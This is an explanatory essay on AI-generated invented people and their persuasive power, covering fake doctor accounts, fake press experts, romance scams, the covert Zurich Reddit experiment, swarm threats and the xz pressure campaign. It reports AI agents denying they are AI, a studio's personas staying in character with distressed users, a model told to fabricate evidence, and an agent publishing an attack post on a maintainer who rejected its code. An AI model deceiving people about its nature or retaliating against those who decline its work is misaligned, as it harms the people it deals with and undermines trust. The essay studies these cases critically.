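The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es tracked 25 Instagram accounts of AI-generated people who called themselves doctors and usually wore a white coat and stethoscope. The accounts had 3.6 million followers and 397 million views by July 2026, according to Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026). In one video, with more than 49 million views, a "doctor" Huang explains how to dissolve kidney stones in three days with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice, a remedy that does not work. Sixteen of the accounts sold products, mostly food supplements, and five promoted the same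 powdered drink. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) also identified 232 Facebook accounts that shared supposed health advice. They had a combined 81.5 million followers, although that total may count the same person many times and not all of the accounts posed as doctors.

People can also cite an invented doctor to persuade each other. Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes a woman who was arguing with a relative about hydrogen peroxide. The relative sent her a video in which "Dr. John Valentine" recommended soaking your feet in the chemical before bed. The video had more than 275,000 likes.

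Most countries keep a register of doctors that people can check, but few will do so over a one-minute video, and they may not know which country's register to try. The Instagram accounts did give some clues, since all but one were less than a year old and 11 had changed their names. "Dr. Marlon Campbell" had begun as a lemon in a white coat, then became a doctor with Asian features, and finally a Black American. But three accounts had Meta's blue badge, which is supposed to show that the company has verified the owner's identity. The badge would have reassured a cautious viewer who looked for it. Meta later told Maldita.es that it was investigating the accounts and had acted against some of them.

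Videos that copy real doctors are digital replicas, and looking up the doctor can make them more convincing. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes fake videos of a Professor Taylor-Robinson talking about the menopause, some based on his appearance before a parliamentary committee. Viewers who looked him up would have found a real professor, though not a menopause expert. As a real person, he could object to the videos, although TikTok did not remove them at first.

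### Experts for the search engines

Invented experts also appear in newspapers. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, lists more than 50 experts who do not seem to exist and who have featured more than 1,000 times in the British media. They include Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychiatrist who worked for a sex-toy retailer. The companies behind such experts mainly want a link from the newspaper's website to their own, because search engines rank a site higher when respected sites link to it. They hardly care whether readers take the advice. The expert has to convince a busy journalist, much as the invented Western journalists from Iran had to convince an editor.

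The advice can still do harm. Some of the experts came from MyJobQuote, a website for finding tradespeople. Waugh told NeoMam, a marketing agency that helped with the research, that experts associated with the site had given advice on gas safety.

Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, examined 250 articles from five British newspapers that quoted experts. In 24 cases (9.6%), the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was unnamed. NeoMam's figure for tabloid articles that began as press releases was 33%, but it also counted real people with no evidence of the expertise they claimed, such as a digital marketer posing as a gardening expert. Both studies searched for phrases like "expert warns", which are typical of stories supplied by PR firms, so neither figure applies to newspaper experts in general.

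NeoMam looked for each expert on the company's website, then on trade and review sites, then on social media. A journalist could do the same, or phone the company and ask to speak to the expert. Such checks can also raise doubts about real people. Press Gazette removed one relationship expert from its list of questionable experts after her employer said that she had 14 years in the business and that it had not supplied the misleading photograph of her. Waugh blames newsrooms as well as AI, because a junior reporter with ten stories to write in a day has little time to check anyone.

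Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely quoted travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was not real, but said her advice came from its staff's experience. That is a better defence than the seller of a fake testimonial has, since travel advice can be sound even if its named author doesn't exist. Still, readers could not tell whose judgment they were relying on.

### Partners with time to listen

Romance fraud depended on invented people long before AI. In *romance-baiting*, scammers build an online relationship with someone, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mostly human trafficking survivors whom syndicates had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. Workers first message large numbers of people and drop those who are poor or too suspicious.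 They then chat with the remaining targets for weeks or months, until senior staff take over to get the money. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which are nearly all text conversation.

The syndicates design personas to discourage questions. One survivor had to play a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask much about that work, and a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money.

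The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described AI running a relationship from start to finish, which still cost more than using forced labour.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could take over the chatting. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to talk on WhatsApp with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of them was really an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which sent short messages with occasional typos, waited before replying and stayed offline at night. The other was a person from the university with six hours' training in scammers' methods. Both followed a friendly, platonic plan based on real scam scripts. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished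 the week.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Several praised how attentive it was, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The experiment does not show that AI is better at this than professional scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so the difference between the apps may explain some of the gap. Installing either app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings, and the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Still, AI can replace most of a syndicate's staff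 without beating its best people, if it can match an ordinary worker at a lower price.

Volunteers learned little by asking a partner directly whether AI was involved. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions and put five versions of the question to each model 20 times. None of the replies disclosed that they came from an AI. Once the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, so they had probably noticed clues and explained them away.

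Testing the investment offers little protection, because the scammers often let victims withdraw a little money early on. A short video call doesn't offer much either, as insiders said they routinely used face-swapping software for these calls.

A network of more than 20 dating apps hired real people to get around video checks. According to Anthropic, a studio in China used Claude to build the apps and run most of the profiles, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social-media follow. These workers often sent messages written by another AI model, choosing from three suggested replies.

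Users had to buy virtual coins once they ran out of free messages, so the studio made money from the conversation itself and didn't need to sell a fake investment. The studio instructed the AI personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for calls or photographs. When no worker was available, the app could show a prerecorded "video", and it tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

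A user who had a live call with one of the workers had good evidence that the woman on the screen was real. The call did not show whether she had written the messages he liked, or whether any of his other matches existed.

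## Does a story told by an invented person change minds?

Text written by AI can change people's opinions, and a conversation with an AI tends to change them more. It is far less clear how much attributing the words to an invented person adds to this effect.

In the TikTok post for Enzo, the app for people on weight-loss injections, a woman weeps in bed. If the post persuades someone to download the app, the reason may be the information in it, since some people want an app that tells them when their next dose is due. The reason may instead be the story, a small drama about a secret and a forgiving sister. Or viewers may trust the woman because she seems to have hidden her own injections.

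Only the woman's identity depends on the pretence that she exists. Enzo's marketers could put the same information in a list of features, or tell the same story and admit that she is fictional. The story could still move people, as novels do. To find out what the pretence adds, experimenters have to compare the same message with and without it. Most experiments on AI persuasion were designed to answer other questions, so it matters what each one varied.

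### Facts against stories

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of facts against stories, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They randomly assigned 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom either to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 positions, for example that the country should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their support on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

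Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions 8.3 points further than in the control group. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised that to 10.6 points. An instruction to tell personal stories made no detectable difference compared with the basic one. Its estimated effect was 0.02 points smaller, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

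| Instruction to the model | Opinion change compared with the basic instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation, third round |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Point to what other people think | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Tell personal stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | – | 4.3 |
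| Appeal to the user's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Listen at length, then persuade | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Stories changed minds by roughly eight points, but did no better than a model that could argue as it liked. The comparison isolates the effect of narrative form fairly well, because in two of the experiment's three rounds the storytelling conversations contained only slightly more checkable claims than the basic ones. In the third round they contained clearly more but persuaded slightly less, though the difference in persuasion could be due to chance.

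Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains much of what makes an AI persuasive. Across the instructions given to the AI, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more opinion change. One exception was the instruction to appeal to what other people think, which produced about 12 claims per conversation but no gain in persuasion from them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when instructed to supply facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

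Researchers told one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. It was not measurably more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to supply facts. However, this was a weak test of lying, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

The people in the models' stories were almost certainly invented too. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use "authentic personal narratives", but about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person" rather than about themselves. A language model in an experiment has no such acquaintances, so participants heard invented testimony at second hand. They also knew that the speaker might be an AI, because the consent form mentioned the possibility. The experiment did not test cases like the weeping woman on TikTok, who claims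 the experience as her own to viewers who may not know that she is AI-generated.

Most of the invented people who sell supplements or praise politicians post videos and never converse with viewers, and a single message is less persuasive than a conversation. In the *Science* experiment, 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by six or seven points, and conversations with the same models moved them about three points more. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

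Even six points may be more than a written message can usually achieve. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, including whether to keep the penny. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. Reading about ten issues in a row may have left people with little attention for any of them, as scrolling through a feed might.

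### What a story may do that facts do not

Psychologists have reasons to expect more from stories. One is *transportation*, a reader's absorption in a story, which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock linked to persuasion in 2000. A reader picturing the sister's text message is not thinking up objections to the app. Another is *identification*, in which the reader takes a character's point of view and starts to want what the character wants. Readers identify more easily with someone similar to them, which may be why Harry Chang, the supplement seller, advised matching the avatar's age to the customer's.

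Neither process requires the audience to believe that the character exists, but if they do, the story also becomes evidence. A novel about a woman who recovers her health by eating beetroot might leave a reader feeling hopeful. The same story from a customer the reader believes is real also gives the reader a reason to think that beetroot works.

The result in *Science* is compatible with all of this. An anecdote of a few sentences in the middle of a conversation about housing policy is unlikely to absorb anyone, though a video of someone telling the story in tears might. The experiment shows that anecdotes are unlikely to help much when an AI argues a political case in text.

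People may also overestimate how much stories move them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants debated with a language model, and those who changed their minds rated its use of personal stories as its most persuasive strategy. Half the ratings for stories were favourable, compared with 34% for logical appeals. But the ratings only measure what people think persuaded them, and logical appeals still coincided with a change of position half the time. The stories that participants liked were also their own, which the model had reused from the conversation. An invented person can reuse what people tell her about themselves in the same way.

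*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which readers found GPT-4 stories that mirrored their own lives more engaging than stories written by people. This research compared AI and human writers rather than invented and real narrators. Engagement is also closer to transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story, than to a change of mind.

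Sellers and campaigners often care less about what people think than about what they do, and facts seem to lose their advantage when the goal is action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, with a rise of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, with a rise of 23.7 points. Other instructions asked the models to stir emotions, help people plan when to act, or make them imagine regretting not acting.

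None of the eight instructions in the petition study was to tell a story, so stories may or may not change behaviour more than opinions. In that study, opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An invented Trump supporter whose followers are already conservative may therefore persuade few of them to switch parties but still get them to share, donate or turn out.

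### Invented lives on r/changemyview

The best-known experiment with invented speakers took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, even partly, they award its writer a "delta". In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began replying to posts there with AI-written comments, without telling anyone.

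Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may trust a counsellor's judgment about trauma, and they may hesitate to contradict a rape victim even if they see a flaw in her argument. A Black man's opposition to Black Lives Matter is also evidence about what Black people think, so if he does not exist, readers have received false information along with the argument.

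The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. Software picked out new posts that the models could answer without knowledge of recent events, then assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the *personalised* condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments.
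- In the *community-aligned* condition, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

The system generated 16 candidate replies for each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply usually appeared about 15 minutes later.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
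|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments won deltas roughly three to six times as often as human ones. The generic version did better than 96% of the forum's "experts", users who had each won at least 30 deltas before the experiment. Knowing something about the poster hardly helped, which fits the *Science* experiment, where personalisation added less than half a point. According to the team, no forum user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

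The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. That rate is lower than the draft's main figures, probably because the total includes further replies in the same discussions and comments on posts that the team left out of its analysis.

### Why the false identities may not have mattered

These success rates don't show whether the trauma counsellor persuaded anyone because of her claimed profession. The team varied how it trained the models and what information they had about the poster, but not whether the commenter claimed an identity. Its draft does not mention the invented identities.

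Comparing the comments that claimed an identity with those that didn't, after the fact, would not solve the problem. An AI account is more likely to claim to be a trauma counsellor under a post about abuse than under one about teachers' pay, and people who post about abuse may be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons.

The comparison with human commenters does not isolate the effect of identity either. On a forum that size, some commenters must have been real counsellors or victims who said so. The AI also had other advantages, such as never replying in a hurry and choosing its best answer from 16. The team did check that quick replies could not explain the gap.

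A simpler explanation is that the models were better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. The Zurich team used older models, but their opponents were Reddit users, few of whom are likely to be elite debaters. A model that skilled may be persuasive without pretending to be a counsellor.

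The gap between the AI and human success rates may be smaller than it looks. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this would have raised the AI's success rate, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human figures also excluded deleted posts. A delta is also a public gesture in a forum that exists to award them, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought.

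### An experiment without consent

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

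The last point is partly right. People who know that a commenter is an AI will not react as they would to someone they believe is human, and volunteers in a paid survey may not behave as they do on Reddit. But the researchers had other options. They could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone without their consent.

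Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The posters had come to the forum to discuss their opinions, some on painful subjects, with other people. Some received replies from a made-up survivor, and in the personalised condition a model guessed posters' ethnicity and politics from their old comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was concerned about the forum itself, because users have less reason to take part if they can no longer trust that they are arguing with people.

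A university ethics committee had approved the research, but Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values and the project then went further. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially declined to stop publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

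That position changed after Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and the company began making formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The team withdrew public access to its draft, though Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

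The university's argument that the experiment produced important insights is weakest for the invented identities. The experiment did provide evidence that AI-written arguments can succeed on a real forum. But its design never varied the identities, so the researchers learned nothing about the effects of deceiving people about rape and race. The comparison between the three conditions would have been just as informative if they had told the models never to claim a personal history.

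One moderator argued that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation of an individual or entity. That requires a broad reading of "impersonate", since the counsellor and the survivor were not real people.

### Advertisements and health messages

A more practical question for advertisers is whether AI can do a copywriter's work. In their second study, Meguellati and colleagues had 800 people choose between AI-generated and human-made advertisements built on the same principle of persuasion. Participants chose the AI version 59.1% of the time. That share was highest, at 63.0%, for advertisements that appealed to authority, and almost as high for those that appealed to consensus. Participants' comments suggested that the AI advertisements seemed more aspirational and that their words and pictures fitted together better.

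This result makes it less likely that clumsy scripts will give invented doctors away. But participants chose the advertisement they preferred, and people can like an advertisement without believing it or buying anything. The study also compared only two ways of appealing to authority, and did not test a real authority against an invented one or against none. Participants who correctly spotted an AI advertisement were less likely to choose it, although 29.4% still did.

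The research on health messages has a similar limit. Meguellati and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3 as more effective than official guidance. People also responded differently depending on whether a message was labeled as written by an AI or by a human. The labels come closer to testing the effect of identity, but saying that a human wrote a message claims much less than saying that the writer is a doctor or had the disease.

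The closest evidence on testimonials in this research is a study of consumer complaints, which Dalmiere and colleagues summarise. Texts by ChatGPT had a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the original human ones. A complaint is a first-person account of an experience, so better wording can apparently make such an account more effective. However, a real customer would get the same benefit from ChatGPT as an invented one.

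### The missing comparison

None of these experiments keeps the message the same and varies only whether the speaker claims to have lived through what it describes, so they cannot show how much of an invented person's influence comes from that claim.

The experiment would not be hard to design. One group of readers would see an argument about, say, the treatment of abuse victims. A second group would see the same argument from someone who says she is a trauma counsellor, and a third from someone who says she heard it from a counsellor. Language models make these versions easier to prepare. Argyle (2025) proposes using them in persuasion experiments like well-trained actors in a laboratory, changing one part of an argument while keeping its tone, style and format the same. Participants could agree beforehand to a study of online arguments that might include false information, and learn afterwards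 which parts were untrue.

An experiment testing whether a claimed identity makes comments more persuasive would need to be large. Suppose the identity raises the share of successful comments from 12% to 17%, a big effect for a few words of biography. By the usual formula, the experiment would need about 770 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The Zurich team analysed 478 posts in total, so it would probably have missed the effect even if it had assigned identities at random.

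According to older theories of persuasion, people who are paying close attention judge a message mainly by its arguments, while people who are distracted or in a hurry rely more on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. If that is right, a false identity would matter least to users of a forum like r/changemyview, who have asked for arguments and mean to read them, and more to someone who watches a man in a white coat for 20 seconds on Instagram.

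Trust in a speaker can make a large difference to persuasion. In the final trials of the experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI persuaders with a record of being helpful won agreement 90% of the time, compared with 55% for those with a mixed record. But the helpful persuaders had earned that trust through earlier dealings with the participants, as a romance scammer does over weeks of chat, whereas the counsellor on Reddit asked for trust in her first sentence.

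## Does a crowd of invented people change minds?

The invented trauma counsellor on r/changemyview argued alone. An operator with many accounts can have others agree with her, and readers may be less willing to doubt a claim when a dozen strangers make it than when only one does.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people go along with a group. *Informational influence* means taking what others say as evidence. If ten customers report that a supplement eased their joint pain, a reader may conclude that it works. *Normative influence* comes from the wish to fit in. Someone may agree with a group she thinks is wrong to avoid being the only one who disagrees.

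In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as another line, after the rest of the group, all secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the figure at 32%, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) puts it at 37%. Asch also found that one ally who gave the right answer removed most of the effect. This is a problem for anyone running fake accounts on a public forum, because a real user can always turn up and disagree.

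Asch's participants also had to answer aloud in front of the group. Someone reading comments alone can disagree silently, so the pressure to fit in is probably weaker online unless she posts under her own name.

### Ten testimonies from one operator

It is usually sensible to treat agreement among many people as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplement works. She then reads ten testimonies, each 1.5 times likelier to appear if it works than if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 for each independent testimony. Her odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Ten independent testimonies multiply them by about 57.7, to 14.4, which is a probability of about 94%.

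Now suppose one operator would have produced all ten testimonies whether or not the supplement worked. The testimonies are equally likely either way, so she should multiply her odds by 1 and stay at 20%. She did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the testimonies were independent.

A slight suspicion should make a large difference. Suppose the supplement has only a few customers, each with a 60% chance of praising it if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Even if it worked, ten real customers would all praise it less than 1% of the time, while an operator's ten invented customers always would. If all ten praise it, a reader who began with a 1% suspicion of an operator should therefore raise that suspicion to 28%.

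| Testimonies, all favourable | Probability that it works, if all are independent | If one operator wrote them all | If the reader began with a 1% suspicion of an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| 5 | 65% | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 94% | 20% | 28% |

For a suspicious reader, five favourable testimonies are better evidence than ten, because ten seem too good to be true. A careful operator would therefore have a few personas complain about the taste. But if the ten customers are real, the suspicious reader has discounted good evidence.

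### When several AIs agree

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed the results for 93 participants. The agents had cartoon faces and introduced themselves. Every participant got the same arguments, which the agents took turns presenting when there was more than one, so any difference between the groups should have come from the number of speakers.

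When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved the participant's opinion about 0.5 points towards their side on a six-point scale. A single agent moved it about 0.2 points the other way. Five agents did no better than three, and some participants who faced five moved further away from the agents' position. On one of the two topics, the number of agents made no detectable difference. Participants also reported more pressure to agree when they faced several agents.

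Each group had only about 30 people, so a repeat could produce quite different results. Participants also knew the agents were AI, so they had little reason to count three agents as three independent witnesses. People who mistook the agents for humans would have had more reason to do so, and might have changed their opinions more. On the other hand, a live conversation probably puts more pressure on people than a page of comments.

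Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people rely too much on AIs that agree. Their 348 participants made predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answers. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers agreed, participants tended to rely on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, as an ally did in Asch's experiments.

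Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and Tsuchiya and Baba built all the advisers for a given task from the same 500 training cases. Agreement among the advisers was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Making the advisers seem more human did not increase the pressure to conform on average, so a crowd's size and unanimity may matter more than how human its members seem, at least for judgments of this kind.

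### Fake votes and anonymous comments

An operator can also create the appearance of agreement without writing anything. In a 2013 study in *Science*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor experimented on more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing website, giving a random selection of them one fake "up" vote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up too, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake "down" vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

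A comment's score measures approval, and a reader can approve of a comment without changing her mind about its subject. But many websites put high-scoring comments at the top, so a few early fake votes can affect which arguments people read.

In the preregistered experiment described in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), participants gave an opinion and then saw comments of unknown origin. Seeing the comments made them more likely to switch to the opinion expressed there. The comments could raise the ranking of an opinion that was not the most popular. Participants who were confident in their original opinion switched less, which suggests that fake commenters will have more success with people who have not thought much about a subject.

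Simulations containing only AI agents can test much larger crowds, but they are weaker evidence about people. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of small social networks, each with 18 to 42 agents. When one agent had instructions to promote a policy, the others generally moved towards its position. When a second agent argued the opposite, the other agents ended up much closer to the opinion the underlying model gave without persuasion. These "opinions" were scores calculated from a language model's answers, and the agents had no friends or party to be loyal to. Unlike Song and colleagues' experiment, the simulations did include somebody arguing for the other side.

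### The swarm argument and its critics

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI will make false consensus much more convincing. They define a "swarm" as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. The accounts need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

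They argue that older fake accounts behave so similarly that software can spot them, whereas swarm accounts could each have their own style and posting habits. Swarm accounts could also join communities that dislike one another and make the same claim in each community's language. The claim would then seem to have unusually broad support, since agreement between opponents is usually better evidence than agreement between friends. Real people would adopt the claim because their peers seemed to have done so, and would then repeat it, adding real support to the fake support.

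Schroeder and colleagues think a crowd of invented people would damage more than individual opinions. The average of many people's judgments can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if those judgments are fairly independent. Fabricated discussions could also end up in the data that companies use to train language models, so someone who turned from social media to a chatbot might get the same false claims.

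They present these harms as possible rather than certain. Some of the capabilities already exist. The operator who ran more than 100 political personas for clients had Claude decide which posts each persona should like or ignore. Other recent campaigns, such as the pro-Trump avatars with identical captions, are much cruder.

The main objection is that most people never see such campaigns, and many of those who do already agree with them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the best-known evidence for this, a 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016. The study found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and that exposure was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the Russian accounts.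 The study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency depended on human staff, who were expensive and slow, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. The point about staff is only a partial answer, because people don't have more time to read the extra material an operator can write with AI.

A swarm would be more likely to change minds if its accounts became trusted members of real communities. Jenna Abrams managed something like this on Twitter, but a team spent years running her account. AI could make it affordable to run thousands of accounts with the same patience, though it could not make anyone follow them. The 2016 study does not rule out persuasion by such accounts, or effects too small for it to detect, which might still matter in a close election.

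Limited attention is less of an obstacle when the audience is small. On a mailing list with a handful of active members, two or three invented people can look like a majority.

### Pressure on one person

In 2022 Lasse Collin was the unpaid maintainer of xz, free file-compression software that many Linux systems use. The programmer Russ Cox recounts in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that someone using the name "Jia Tan" had been sending Collin harmless improvements since October 2021. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related version of the software. Collin apologised for the delay and mentioned that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

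The complaints grew harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, and Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of the year, Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux machines. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it the following month, before most users had installed the compromised version.

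Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake, because their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They are not known to have been AI-generated, and they sent these emails months before ChatGPT was released. They used both kinds of influence on Collin. Their complaints looked like evidence that users were unhappy, and also made him feel he was letting people down.

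Cox writes that the pressure worked, but it is hard to tell how much the pressure contributed. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest emails arrived, and Tan had done months of useful work by then. The fake users may only have sped up a handover that an overworked volunteer already wanted.

A cruder attempt on another project suggests that Tan's useful work mattered. Openwall (2024), a security mailing list, carried a warning about similar emails that the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after JavaScript software, had received under different names. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and to make them maintainers, although they had contributed little to it. The foundation did not give them access. One member of the list pointed out that Tan, by contrast, had contributed for some time before seeking control.

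In February 2026 an AI agent put pressure on another volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. The agent, "MJ Rathbun", had proposed a small speed improvement, which Shambaugh rejected because contributions had to come from people, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It also replied to the rejection with a link to the post, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who reproduces part of the exchange (Willison 2026).

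The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it did not tell the agent to attack anyone. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are informed guesses, since nobody outside can check the owner's account.

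MJ Rathbun was a single agent, not a crowd of invented people, and its profile made fairly clear that it was an AI. Its attack did not persuade Shambaugh to accept the code. But its owner apparently sent only messages of five to ten words, whereas somebody had to write every email from Kumar and Ens. A person who wanted to harass a volunteer could give 20 such agents human names and separate accounts. Schroeder and colleagues worry that such an attack might lead politicians, journalists and academics to withdraw from public life before anyone realised that their critics were fake.

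### Invented people in opinion polls

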